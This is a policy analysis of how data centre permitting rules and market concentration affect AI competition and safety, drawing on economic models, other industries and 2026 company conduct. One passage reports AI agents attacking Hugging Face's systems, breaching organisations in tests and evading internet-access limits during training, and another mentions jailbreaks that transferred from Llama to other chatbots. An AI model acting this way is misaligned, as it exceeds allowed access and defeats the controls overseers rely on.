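In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) considers how a developer could use extra time to lower conditional risk. The developer first puts all its compute into safety research, then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed. With a delay of at most a year, one version of this plan cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 8 per cent. The figure depends on how productive safety research is, which Gan calls the paper's central unknown.

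The plan also depends on compute continuing to grow during the delay. In Gan's example, compute quadruples in a year, so a developer that starts a year late can follow its original path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and can use much of the rest for safety. A pause in data centre permits could prevent that growth. The developer would then wait without gaining the spare compute that makes the plan so effective. Gan's result is therefore weak support for slowing AI by restricting construction.

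### Four rules and their effects on speed and safety

The following table is an inference from the results of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who don't analyse permitting rules. "Few" and "many" mean below and above their critical number. Each row assumes that the rule binds and that developers can't avoid it by building elsewhere.

| Rule | Number of firms | Compute per firm | Arrival | Conditional risk, few firms | Conditional risk, many firms |
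|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed entry cost keeps one firm out and the others take over its compute | Falls | Rises | Later | Falls | Falls |
| Per-megawatt charge keeps nobody out | Same | Falls | Later | Rises | Falls |
| Cap per firm, no new firms | Same | Falls for the largest | Later | Probably rises | Probably falls |
| Cap per firm, new firms take up the freed compute | Rises | Falls on average | Sooner | Rises | Rises |
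| Quota cuts total compute, same firms | Same | Falls | Later | Rises | Falls |
| Existing quota divided among more firms | Rises | Falls | Sooner | Rises | Rises |

A per-megawatt charge that drives out a firm makes compute more expensive and leaves fewer rivals. If there are many firms, both changes lower conditional risk. If there are few, losing a rival lowers the risk but more expensive compute raises it, and the public results don't show which effect is larger. The effect of dividing a smaller quota among more firms is just as uncertain if there were many firms to begin with, because less compute lowers the risk while extra rivals raise it.

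The effect of a cap without new firms is uncertain because it restrains only the largest firm, and the others may speed up or slow down in response. Gan calculates how equal firms respond when one of them slows down slightly. With two firms, the other slows down too. With three, the others slow down only if the commercial prize is more than three times what a firm would be worth without it, and with four, only if it is more than eight times. Otherwise they speed up. A cap on one firm is therefore more likely to slow its rivals when there are few of them, although Gan assumes that the firms start level, and the largest real firm may be well ahead.

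Jensen and colleagues' result would change several of the entries. A per-megawatt charge raises conditional risk if θ is below α/β and lowers it if θ is above α/β, whether there are few firms or many. The entries for the fixed entry cost don't depend on that condition, but they would reverse if Polborn's earlier model described the race better.

A fixed entry cost therefore seems more likely than a per-megawatt charge to reduce conditional risk, provided it is large enough to keep out a frontier developer. Few real permitting costs are nearly that large. If a rule only reduces the number of landlords, there is no reason to expect the benefit in the top row.

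### What the example rule does to speed and safety

The example rule's charges would hardly change conditional risk. Its per-megawatt charge adds 2.6 per cent to the cost of a working data centre. In the calculation with two developers, that increase would lower the chance of avoiding disaster by about 0.07 percentage points if θ is 0.5 and raise it by about 0.04 points if θ is 1.5, even if every state adopted the rule. Keeping out the third of three developers would raise that chance by roughly 9 points, but the review has only about a 0.3 per cent chance of doing so, so its expected effect is about 0.03 points. The one-year wait could matter more. A developer with 3,000 MW elsewhere that planned to add 1,000 MW in the state would have a quarter less compute than planned for a year, unless it could rent compute or build in another state. A rival that had applied earlier would be exempt and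 lose nothing. The exemption would work like a subsidy that the state awarded by application date, without considering which developer was safer.

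## Testing the claim that concentration helps safety

The race models suggest that frontier developers take more care when they have fewer rivals. But a company may also spend on safety to attract customers, and a company without rivals has less reason to do so. Nobody has measured how AI safety changes with the number of frontier developers, so the available evidence comes from models of AI markets, studies of older industries, one laboratory experiment and the conduct of AI companies in 2026.

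### Safety as a way to win sales

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an AI supply chain in which one *upstream provider* trains a general model and several *downstream firms* build it into competing products. In the paper's example, the downstream firms are travel agencies, which lose reputation or pay a fine if their chatbots give customers bad legal advice.

The provider first decides how much safety training to give the general model. Each downstream firm then negotiates a fee, decides how much extra safety training its own product needs, and chooses how much to sell. Each unit it sells costs

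*c* = *a* + *b*/(*k* + *n*^ρ)^β.

Here *k* is the firm's own safety training and *n* is the provider's, both measured in data points. The exponent β measures how quickly accidents fall as training increases, and ρ is below 1 because the provider's data suit a particular product less well than the firm's own. The cost of accidents that training can prevent is *b*, and *a* covers everything else.

A firm that prevents accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more. It takes some of those extra sales from rivals, which raises its own profit but not the industry's. Tsoy therefore finds that competing firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

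This doesn't mean adding firms makes products safer. The next table applies Tsoy's formulas to invented values, with β = 1 and products halfway between unrelated and identical. It assumes the provider does so little safety training that the downstream firms add some of their own. The index is 100 for two competing firms.

| Downstream firms | Safety training behind each product | Level that maximises industry profit | Level that maximises the gain to firms and customers |
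|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87 | 115 |
| 3 | 93 | 72 | 102 |
| 5 | 83 | 54 | 86 |
| 10 | 67 | 33 | 65 |

In every row, competing firms invest more than they would if they acted together to maximise profit. But each firm invests less as rivals arrive, because a firm with fewer sales has fewer accidents to prevent. Going from two firms to five raises accidents per sale by about a fifth. The last column leaves out the harm that accidents do to customers, so the best level for society could be higher.

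The trend can reverse when there are very many downstream firms. The provider may then do so much safety training that the firms add none, and each new customer gives the provider a reason to do more.

### How many providers?

In Tsoy's model, frontier developers are upstream providers, and a provider may invest too little in safety training. Its training saves money for every firm that uses its AI model, but it recovers only part of that saving through fees. If the provider has half the bargaining power, charges a subscription, and ρ is 0.5, Tsoy's formulas imply that it does only a quarter of the safety training that would be best for the industry. As long as the downstream firms do some training of their own, they make up the difference and the products end up equally safe, but each firm pays for work that the provider could have done once.

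Tsoy suggests in an appendix that having several providers to choose from would let downstream firms negotiate lower fees but would not change safety investment. This argument is only a sketch and seems incomplete. In Tsoy's own formula, a provider does more safety training when it serves more firms, because one round of training benefits them all. With the values above, a provider that lost half its customers to a new rival would do only a quarter as much safety training. If that is right, the model supports competition among downstream firms but concentration among frontier developers.

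Tsoy limits the analysis to lower-impact errors, such as toxic or misleading answers, and leaves out catastrophes. The firms in the model invest in safety because accidents cost them money, whereas most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Tsoy's result is therefore compatible with the race models. Competition could make chatbots more reliable while making developers less careful about rarer, larger dangers.

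### Newcomers held to a lower standard

Tsoy also assumes that more safety training never makes a product less useful. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Safety vs. Performance*, assume that safety and usefulness conflict. In their model, each company divides its training data between examples of the most useful answer and the safest one. An established company has to meet a strict safety standard to protect its reputation. A newcomer faces a looser standard because it has fewer users to discover its mistakes and some laws are stricter for models trained with more compute.

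Jagadeesan and colleagues calculate how much data the newcomer needs to match the established company's performance. A newcomer that faces no safety standard needs only a finite amount, even when the established company has unlimited data. This is because the established company must meet a strict standard, which limits how useful its model can become however much data it has.

When the established company's data are also limited, the amount of data the newcomer needs depends on how much the established company has. If the established company's dataset is small, the newcomer needs about as much. In a middle range, a tenfold increase in the established company's data raises the newcomer's requirement by a factor of only 5.6, based on a value estimated from language models. Beyond that range, the requirement stops growing.

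Entry is harder for a newcomer with its own safety standard. Each time the gap between the two standards halves, the newcomer needs nearly eight times as much data, and about 15 times as much once the gap is small. Lenient treatment therefore makes entry much easier, but the newcomer's model is less safe. A permitting rule that kept such companies out could raise average safety even if it didn't mention AI.

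This is less likely at the frontier. A developer that trains on hundreds of megawatts attracts attention from the start, and laws based on training compute apply to it however new it is. The model also assumes the lower standard, and it represents AI training with linear regression, a simple statistical method. It leaves out the cost of chips and permits, which may keep out a newcomer that has enough data.

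### A few dominant firms

*Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) sets out the broader case for and against concentration. Vipra and Korinek wrote when OpenAI was the clear leader, and they expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards a *natural monopoly*, in which one firm can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. That had not happened by the end of 2025, when five developers were using large amounts of compute and the biggest had only about 28 per cent of their combined total. The paper's safety arguments don't depend on the forecast.

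One argument for concentration is that fewer developers are easier to monitor. A regulator with 20 specialists can assign ten to each of two developers but only four to each of five. A dominant developer also has less reason to rush, and it may have money to spare for safety research.

Spare money can also speed up the development of dangerous systems. Vipra and Korinek point out that monopoly profits would help a developer build more powerful models sooner, and that a dominant buyer could pressure chip suppliers and skilled staff. Whether monopoly profits improve safety therefore depends on how the developer uses them.

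Concentration also risks making companies complacent. When customers can't switch to a competitor, a company has less reason to improve the quality of its product, including its safety features. Vipra and Korinek also expect companies in a concentrated market to gain more from lobbying. This weakens the argument about monitoring, because a regulator may have more trouble overruling two developers even if it can inspect them more easily.

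A failure in a dominant model could also affect everyone who uses it. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use AI models to check prescriptions, and each model has a 1 per cent chance of a serious hidden error each year.

| | One model for all | Five models, 200 hospitals each |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of hospitals affected a year | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that some hospitals are affected | 1% | 4.9% |
| Chance that all are affected in the same year | 1% | 1 in 10 billion |

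Having five models is better than having one if 1,000 simultaneous failures would do far more damage than five separate groups of 200. But if any single failure would be a catastrophe, as it might be if a developer lost control of its model, the second row is the relevant one, and five developers are almost five times as dangerous as one.

The figure of one in 10 billion assumes that the models fail independently, which may not be true of real models. Vipra and Korinek cite researchers who used Meta's openly released Llama model to devise attacks that also defeated the safety restrictions of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. If rival models share weaknesses, adding more of them gives less protection than the table suggests.

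### Nuclear plants that had to compete

Studies of older industries can show whether competition has harmed safety. One of the best comparisons comes from nuclear power. Around 2000, price-regulated US utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that charged market prices for electricity. Critics feared that the new owners would cut corners on safety.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at the reactors that changed owners with the change at the others over the same years. This method, *difference-in-differences*, removes the effects of nationwide trends and of any lasting differences between the two groups. Safety improved at the reactors with new owners. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) reports fewer fires, fewer unplanned power changes, fewer serious enforcement actions and less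 radiation exposure for workers. Such events are rare, so the estimates are imprecise.

The reactors also produced more electricity, and Hausman thinks the two improvements have the same cause. A reactor is cheap to run once built, so at market prices each day of operation earned a large profit. Accidents can shut a reactor down, which gave the owners a strong reason to prevent them.

In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) dispute the size of the improvement. When they corrected several problems in the data and methods of research that uses emergency shutdowns to measure safety, the effect became much smaller. It was no longer statistically significant in data from before 2008, or when they left out 2008 and 2009. It is therefore safer to conclude that competition did no measurable harm than that it improved safety.

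Even this conclusion is about exposure to market prices, not the number of competitors. In the working paper, Hausman (2011) mentions that supporters of the sales expected both consolidation and deregulation to improve management. If specialist companies ran several reactors each, part of any improvement could have come from having fewer operators. Hausman adds that the study could not measure the risk of a catastrophe, and that the result probably depended on a strict regulator that could close an unsafe plant.

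*Uranium Triangle* (2022), another nuclear study, considers permits directly and finds that reactors whose operating licences took 1 per cent longer to obtain had 0.4 per cent fewer reported low-level incidents. This is a correlation, so the delay may not have caused the difference. Nuclear officials also use the review to examine the reactor's safety, whereas a longer data centre review gives officials no chance to find faults in an AI model.

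### Airlines with little money

If dominant firms are safer because they have money to spare, unprofitable firms should have more accidents. Nancy Rose tested this in *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), using records of 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. Less profitable airlines had higher rates of accidents and other incidents, and the link was strongest among the smaller airlines.

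Rose's finding supports the idea that firms under financial pressure neglect safety, but it is weaker evidence that concentration helps safety. Bad management may cause both an airline's low profits and its accidents. Low profits also have causes other than competition, such as expensive fuel.

In 1978, Congress gave airlines much more freedom to set fares and enter new routes. New airlines entered the market, and the accident rate kept falling. Competition could have done some harm that was hidden by better aircraft and air traffic control, but any such harm was too small to stop the accident rate from falling.

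An unprofitable AI developer can still have plenty of money from investors. A closer parallel to a struggling airline would be a developer running out of funding, whether or not it has many rivals.

### The dispute over banks

Economists have argued for decades about whether competition makes banks reckless. Michael Keeley's *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990) argues that it does. A bank with few competitors can expect large future profits, which it would lose if it failed. Suppose a gamble has an 80 per cent chance of earning a bank $10 million and a 20 per cent chance of destroying it. The expected gain is $8 million. If the bank's future profits are worth $60 million, the expected loss is $12 million and the bank refuses the gamble. If competition has reduced those profits to $30 million, the expected loss is $6 million and the bank accepts. Insured depositors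 have little reason to object, because the insurer repays them if the bank fails.

Keeley found that large US banks with more market power held more capital. They also paid lower interest on big uninsured deposits, which suggests depositors considered them safer.

John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló replied in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005) that Keeley's argument leaves out the borrowers. A bank with market power charges higher interest, which encourages borrowers to take more risk. Suppose a business borrows $100 and can choose between two projects. One has a 95 per cent chance of paying $125, the other a 70 per cent chance of paying $130, and both pay nothing if they fail.

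| Interest rate | Business's expected gain from the safer project | Expected gain from the riskier project |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $19.00 | $17.50 |
| 15% | $9.50 | $10.50 |

At 5 per cent interest the business chooses the safer project, and at 15 per cent it chooses the riskier one. The bank with market power, which charges the higher rate, then has more borrowers who can't repay. Boyd, De Nicoló and Abu Al Jalal supported this in *Bank Risk-Taking and Competition Revisited* (2006), where they found that banks in more concentrated markets were more likely to fail, using data on about 2,500 US banks and on banks in 134 other countries.

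David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo showed in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?* (2010) that both arguments can hold in one market. Cheaper loans are more likely to be repaid, but they earn the bank less to cover the loans that default. In their model, a bank's risk of failure often falls as the first competitors arrive, then rises as more arrive.

The empirical studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Keeley measured market power by comparing a bank's stock market value with the book value of its assets, while Boyd and colleagues measured market concentration. A well-run bank can be highly profitable in a crowded market, so the two measures can give different results.

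Both mechanisms have counterparts in AI. A developer that expects large future profits has more to lose from a disaster that would ruin it. But a dominant developer can charge downstream firms more, which raises their costs, and in Tsoy's formulas firms with higher costs sell less and do less safety training.

### Which conditions carry over

| Industry | What made carelessness expensive for the firm | Counterpart for an AI developer |
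|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | A shutdown cost large profits, and a regulator could order one | Outages cost sales, but the United States has no equivalent of the nuclear regulator for AI models |
| Airlines | Crashes are public, and official investigators explain them | Some incidents become public, often because the company discloses them |
| Banks | Failure destroyed future profits | A ruinous accident would do the same, but most of the harm could fall on others |

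In each industry, there were enough accidents or failures for researchers to compare firms and for firms to learn what an accident would cost them. There are also enough everyday AI errors, such as false answers or leaked data, to do both, so the nuclear result is some evidence that competition need not make those errors more common. The nuclear result is poor evidence about a catastrophe that has never happened, especially where no regulator can stop an unsafe firm.

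### A race in the laboratory

An experiment can avoid some of these problems because researchers set the rules. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to act as companies racing to develop a technology. They analysed the choices of 338 participants, who played in pairs.

In each round, a participant chose safe or unsafe development. The safe choice moved them forward 1 step, while the unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. After five rounds, the race had a one in five chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, but could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback rose with the winner's share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. With a maximum of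 60 per cent, a winner who chose unsafe development in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that participants would choose safe development more often at 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, and that people who disliked risk in a separate test would choose it more often than others. Neither prediction held. When they then looked for other patterns, they found that participants were more likely to make the unsafe choice if their opponent had just made it. For a participant who was level with the opponent and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one.

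The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both participants had just played safe, being one step further ahead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For a participant who had just made the unsafe choice while the opponent played safe, the estimates suggest that being further ahead slightly increased those odds. Because the researchers found these patterns after their predictions had failed, another experiment would need to confirm them.

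The experiment can't show whether concentration helps safety, because every participant had exactly one rival. The setbacks also harmed only the person who had taken the risk, whereas the race models mainly concern harm to everyone. Participants copied their opponents' unsafe choices, which seems to be the most relevant result for AI companies. If companies do the same, a careless developer could make its rivals less careful, even in a market with only two firms.

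### What AI companies did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy on when to stop developing a model. It had promised to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

This is direct evidence that competition affects what a developer is willing to promise. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the number of competitors, because one close rival is enough to remove a lead that a developer would keep over four distant ones. A permitting rule that removed the weakest of five developers would leave the leader just as far ahead of its nearest rival.

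Developers did pause later that year, despite close competition. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during tests, paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, an OpenAI agent evaded limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models and said it would resume only with additional safeguards.

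These pauses show that a developer can slow down even when it has several strong rivals. But each followed an incident at the company that paused, when the danger was already public or soon would be, so they are weak evidence that a developer would pause before anything had gone wrong. They also can't show whether having fewer rivals would have led to longer pauses or made the incidents less likely.

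The companies also responded to each other's promises. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to control its pace, and Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would match the commitment. Three days later, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

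Concentration makes it easier for companies to match each other's safety commitments, because each has only a few others to watch and a single refusal is obvious. But only two of the five leading developers had committed to admitting evaluators by mid-September, so even five may be too many for an agreement that depends on everyone joining. Such a promise is also easy to keep until the evaluators ask for something that would delay a release.

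### The missing data on safety spending

No public dataset appears to show what AI developers spend on safety each year. Even if every developer published comparable figures, researchers would struggle to isolate the effect of the number of firms on spending. Five developers followed for six years would provide 30 observations, but all five would face the same number of rivals in any one year. The number of rivals could therefore take at most six values, and much else in AI would have changed over those years.

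A developer's lead over its nearest competitor would be easier to study because it differs between companies and changes from month to month. Researchers could estimate it from test scores and compare it with how long each company spends testing a model before release. If companies with longer leads also tested for longer, that would support the reasoning behind Anthropic's policy, although a company might also have a lead because it tests less.

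### The example rule and safety spending

The example rule would probably leave the number of frontier developers unchanged, so the arguments about dominant firms hardly apply to it. Its effect on prices is also small. If every state adopted the rule and the cost of compute rose by 2.6 per cent, Tsoy's formulas with β = 1 imply that a downstream firm would do about 1.3 per cent less safety training. This assumes that compute is the firm's only running cost and equals half the highest price any customer would pay. The one-year wait puts a late applicant behind its exempt rivals. The laboratory experiment is weak evidence that the applicant would take more risks to catch up, and under a policy like Anthropic's it would be less likely to pause. An exempt developer with a longer lead could take more care without falling behind, but the rule gives it no additional reason to do so.

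## Choosing a design that protects both entry and safety

The example rule gives earlier applicants a lead over newcomers and requires no safety measures from either group. Both faults come from the rule's design, and a state could choose a different one.

### Fixed fee or per-megawatt charge

With a fixed fee, each applicant pays for its own review. Charging every site the same amount can be fair, because a 1,000 MW site may not take ten times as much work to review as a 100 MW site. A fixed fee also discourages companies from applying for sites they are unlikely to build. But it costs small projects more per megawatt, and a $20 million fee has almost no chance of slowing the AI race by keeping a frontier developer out.

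A state can cover the same costs with a charge per megawatt. Suppose it reviews nine 100 MW sites and one 1,000 MW site, at $20 million per review. The ten reviews cost $200 million, or about $105,000 for each of the 1,900 MW. The charge is $10.5 million for each smaller site and $105 million for the large one. The main objection is that the large site's owner pays about five times what its review costs, and so may challenge the charge in court. If that owner withdraws, the state collects only about half the cost of the other nine reviews.

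The state can discourage speculative applications by requiring a refundable deposit. If the deposit is $5 million per application, a newcomer that borrows it at 10 per cent pays $500,000 a year in interest until construction starts and the state returns the money. A company that files ten applications for every site it builds has to deposit $50 million.

### Limits on the site or on the firm

A site cap is easy to enforce because officials can inspect a building and measure its power connection, but it restrains hyperscalers least. A cap per firm limits concentration directly, but officials have to trace leases to enforce it, and a firm can avoid it by building in a neighbouring state. A capacity quota can favour established firms no matter how the state allocates it.

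If the state mainly wants to stop companies from avoiding its charges, it can keep the 50 MW threshold and count all of a company's sites together. It can also charge only for the megawatts above the threshold, just as income tax applies only to earnings above an allowance. A company that builds 51 MW then pays for one megawatt, so it has little reason to stop at 49. Some companies may set up subsidiaries to claim several allowances. The buyer of the New Carlisle farmland used a shell company, so the state would have to ask who controls each applicant.

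### Grandfathering or equal treatment

The best argument for grandfathering is that companies have already spent money under the old rules. If a state imposes new charges on them, investors will expect it to do so again and demand a higher return. The companies may also sue. Mondaq reports that the developer that sued Hill County, Texas, dropped its case in exchange for $100,000 in legal fees after the county withdrew its moratorium. In California, a developer argues that Imperial County could adopt an emergency moratorium only if it faced an immediate threat. At a hearing in July 2026, the court pressed the county to identify the irreparable harm that justified its moratorium.

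However, an exemption can be worth far more than the money an applicant has already spent. Under the example rule, an earlier applicant with a 100 MW site avoids $120 million in charges and a year's wait, even if it has spent only a few million dollars. The state could instead credit the applicant for what it has spent and can't recover. A developer that had spent $11 million, as the one in Chatham County says it has, would pay $109 million.

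A credit gives developers a reason to exaggerate their spending or to spend quickly before the rule takes effect. The state can limit this by counting only audited spending from before it announced the rule. If a developer has a vested right under state law, the state may have to exempt that developer completely.

### Approval in return for safety duties

Some governments already attach conditions unrelated to AI safety when they approve data centres. Mondaq reports that Michigan legislators have proposed blocking site approvals and grid connections until the operator signs a binding agreement on matters such as local hiring and water use. An authority could attach AI safety and security duties in the same way.

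The argument for attaching duties to faster permits is that companies badly want to open sooner. On the Carnegie figures, opening a year earlier is worth about $543 million to a company that owns a 100 MW site and its chips, so it might accept expensive duties in return for a faster permit.

There are two strong arguments against attaching safety duties to data centre permits. The duties would apply only to new sites, so a developer with enough existing capacity would escape them. They can also add a fixed cost, such as a security team, which falls most heavily on small sites.

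A separate safety law could cover every frontier developer, wherever it trains its models. If a government can pass such a law, it seems better than a permit condition, although firms might offset part of the benefit of required safety research by racing faster.

### Executive Order 14141

President Biden's Executive Order 14141, signed in January 2025, did tie construction to AI safety. Its terms appear in the Federal Register's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). The order told the defence and energy departments to look for at least three sites each on federal land, which they would lease to companies for frontier AI data centres. Companies would compete for the sites, and the winners would have priority for federal permits. In return, the departments were to require the companies to:

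- follow security standards for the buildings, the equipment and the models' parameters;
- sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, then the government's body for testing AI, to help it assess the risks of models developed, run or stored at the site;
- report their investors, and limit the role of any that the departments considered a security risk;
- plan to offer compute they did not need for frontier training to start-ups and small firms on equal terms.

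The testing agreement was weaker than an approval because it set no standard for a model to pass and gave the institute no power to stop a release.

The order also included measures to protect competition. The departments had to consult the Attorney General about the effect of their choices on the AI market. They had to accept at least one bid from a consortium of two or more small or medium-sized organisations, if they received a suitable one. They also had to consider whether a bidder already had a federal site.

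Other terms favoured large companies. Bidders had at most 30 days to submit plans for finance, construction, security and training, and experience with similar projects counted in their favour. The winners would have to pay for environmental reviews, power lines and rent at market rates, and obtain enough new clean power to match their use hour by hour.

President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. The first sites weren't due to reach full capacity until the end of 2027, so the order provides no evidence on whether companies would have kept to these terms or whether small firms would have benefited.

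### Special compute zones

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, argued in its series *Compute in America* that the order did too little to speed up permits and required too little security in return. It also objected to the order's clean power requirement because it expected the first large sites to need natural gas.

IFP proposed "special compute zones", where the federal government would speed up permits and help finance new power plants. In return, AI and computing companies would have to invest in security against theft by foreign states. IFP reasons that a developer that pays for such security on its own may fall behind its rivals, but that getting power sooner would offset this disadvantage.

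The zones would do little for newcomers. IFP wants them to hold clusters of at least 5,000 MW, about five times the size of New Carlisle in October 2026. At New Carlisle's cost per megawatt, a cluster of the minimum size would cost about $190 billion. A government could divide a zone among several smaller companies, but that would change the proposal considerably.

The exchange seems more useful against theft than against accidents. Protection against theft could preserve a leading developer's advantage and so give it more time for precautions. But security doesn't make a model behave safely, and faster construction gives developers more compute for their next model.

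### The federal moratorium bills

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would deny everyone permission to build new AI data centres or upgrade existing ones. The pause would end only when Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation that expressly lifted it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced an identical bill in the House in June, according to Mondaq.

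According to PolicyRisk's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, that legislation would have to require federal review of AI products, share the gains from AI with workers, and let affected communities approve or reject data centres. w.media's *Bernie, AOC propose AI data center moratorium bill* (2026) reports that the bill would also restrict exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar safeguards. This would make it harder for developers to build abroad instead.

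A company can't escape a national pause by moving to another state, as it can with a state moratorium. But existing developers would keep their data centres, while newcomers would have to rent. Because Congress would decide when the pause ends, a developer also couldn't get a permit sooner by being careful. Without an end date, builders would have a reason to stop preparing sites.

The AI Data Center Moratorium Act would not directly stop AI development, because developers could go on training models with the chips they already have. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a press release from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, overstates the bill's direct effect by describing it as a pause in the development of AI for the safety of humanity. The bill might still improve safety by pressing Congress to pass the required law. The Associated Press thought the bill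 unlikely to advance in either chamber, according to PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026).

### Can a planning office judge an AI model?

Planning and grid authorities employ people who understand land, water, noise and electricity, but judging an AI model takes different specialists. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, notes that the US aviation regulator has more than 1,400 engineers, scientists and other experts to certify aircraft. Only about 5 per cent of people with doctorates in AI work in government.

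Building permits also come too early for safety checks on a model, because a company applies for one before the model it will train there exists, and one site may train many models. *Certified Safe* instead proposes that a specialist regulator authorise each very large training run, agree on the tests with the developer, and check the results before the model is released. Because few companies can afford such runs, the regulator would have few cases at once.

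That proposal bases its threshold on training compute, which creates its own risk for small firms. According to the proposal, the cost of reaching the same capabilities could fall from over $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028. Unless the regulator kept revising the threshold, many small developers would soon have to go through the full approval process.

If a specialist regulator issued safety certificates, a planning office would only have to check that a company had the right one. Otherwise, the office would probably have to rely on the company's own assurances, and a safety condition would add paperwork but do little to improve safety.

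### When the builder doesn't train the model

A permit usually binds the builder, which may have no access to the model. At Stargate Abilene, three groups of companies would have to carry out different duties:

| Duty | Who can carry it out | At Abilene |
|---|---|---|
| Guard the building and control who enters | Site owner | Crusoe and its investors |
| Know who is using the chips and for how long | Chip owner | Oracle |
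| Test the model and correct its faults | Developer | OpenAI |

Executive Order 14141 allowed different companies to own and operate a site, and required whichever company owned or operated the data centre to sign the testing agreement. This left a gap, because a landlord could sign the agreement but couldn't hand over a tenant's model for testing.

A government can close this gap by writing the permit so that the owner may rent to a frontier developer only if that developer has its own agreement with the specialist regulator. The developer would send test results straight to the regulator rather than through a landlord that may also train competing models. The main objection is that the penalty for breaking the agreement, closing the site, is hard to use because it also punishes the owner and any other tenants. The regulator therefore needs the power to fine the developer directly.

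### How a weak safety floor can backfire

Dividing duties between companies can create another problem. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a minimum safety standard can make a product less safe if it applies only to the last company in the chain.

In Laufer and colleagues' model, a developer builds a general AI model and a specialist then adapts it for a particular use. Each can add to the product's safety. In the simplest version, revenue equals the product's total safety, and adding an amount *x* costs a company *x*². If the two companies always share the revenue equally, each gains half a unit of revenue for every unit of safety it adds. Each therefore stops at *x* = 0.25, because adding more would cost it more than it earned. The table follows from the model's formulas.

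| Rule | Safety added by developer | Safety added by specialist | Total safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

In the second row, the developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 whatever it receives, so the developer does no safety work. The specialist still complies, because a tiny profit is better than none. On these figures, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, and a floor of 0.38 lowers it by almost a quarter. A floor slightly above 0.5 would raise safety but leave the specialist no profit, which would discourage specialists from entering the market.

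When both companies must meet a strict safety minimum, safety doubles and both earn more. Each benefits from the other's safety work, and under the rule each can count on the other to do its part.

The backfiring result assumes that safety is a single quantity that the developer builds up first and the specialist then adds to. This is reasonable for ordinary mistakes that a specialist can correct, but less so for a model that can help someone make a weapon, because a firm that sells hospital software probably can't remove that ability. Laufer and colleagues prove the effect only for a safety floor on the specialist. In the simple version above, the specialist adds 0.25 whatever it receives from the developer, so a modest floor on the developer alone can't lower safety.

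A permit could create a similar problem if its security duties applied only to the tenant. The builder might leave out security features and expect the tenant to add them later, perhaps at greater cost. Applying the duties to both builder and tenant would prevent this, provided the duties required more than the companies already do.

### Fee relief and subsidies

Governments can also help small firms directly. Current federal support mostly helps data centres above 100 MW. Executive Order 14318 directs the Commerce Department to support qualifying projects, for example with loans, grants or tax incentives.

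A state could charge small firms lower fees and make up the difference by charging large firms more. It should base the fees on the size of the company rather than the site, since a hyperscaler can also build a small site. Funding a regulator through company fees has a precedent. *Certified Safe* reports that such fees provided $2.4 billion of the $4.6 billion that the US Food and Drug Administration budgeted for the safety of medical products in 2024.

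The main objection to funding a regulator through company fees is that the regulator may come to favour the companies that pay them. This danger is greater when few companies pay. If the five leading developers had paid fees in proportion to their compute at the end of 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would together have paid more than half.

The state could also subsidise small firms' compute. Beijing's city government has committed 100 million yuan a year to this, according to Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025) in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*. They model one AI provider and two competing firms that adapt its model, and find that a subsidy benefits customers only when computing or data preparation is fairly cheap. A subsidy might therefore fail to help customers when a permitting rule has made compute expensive. Their finding does not cover catastrophic risk.

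### Reserved capacity, public compute and public developers

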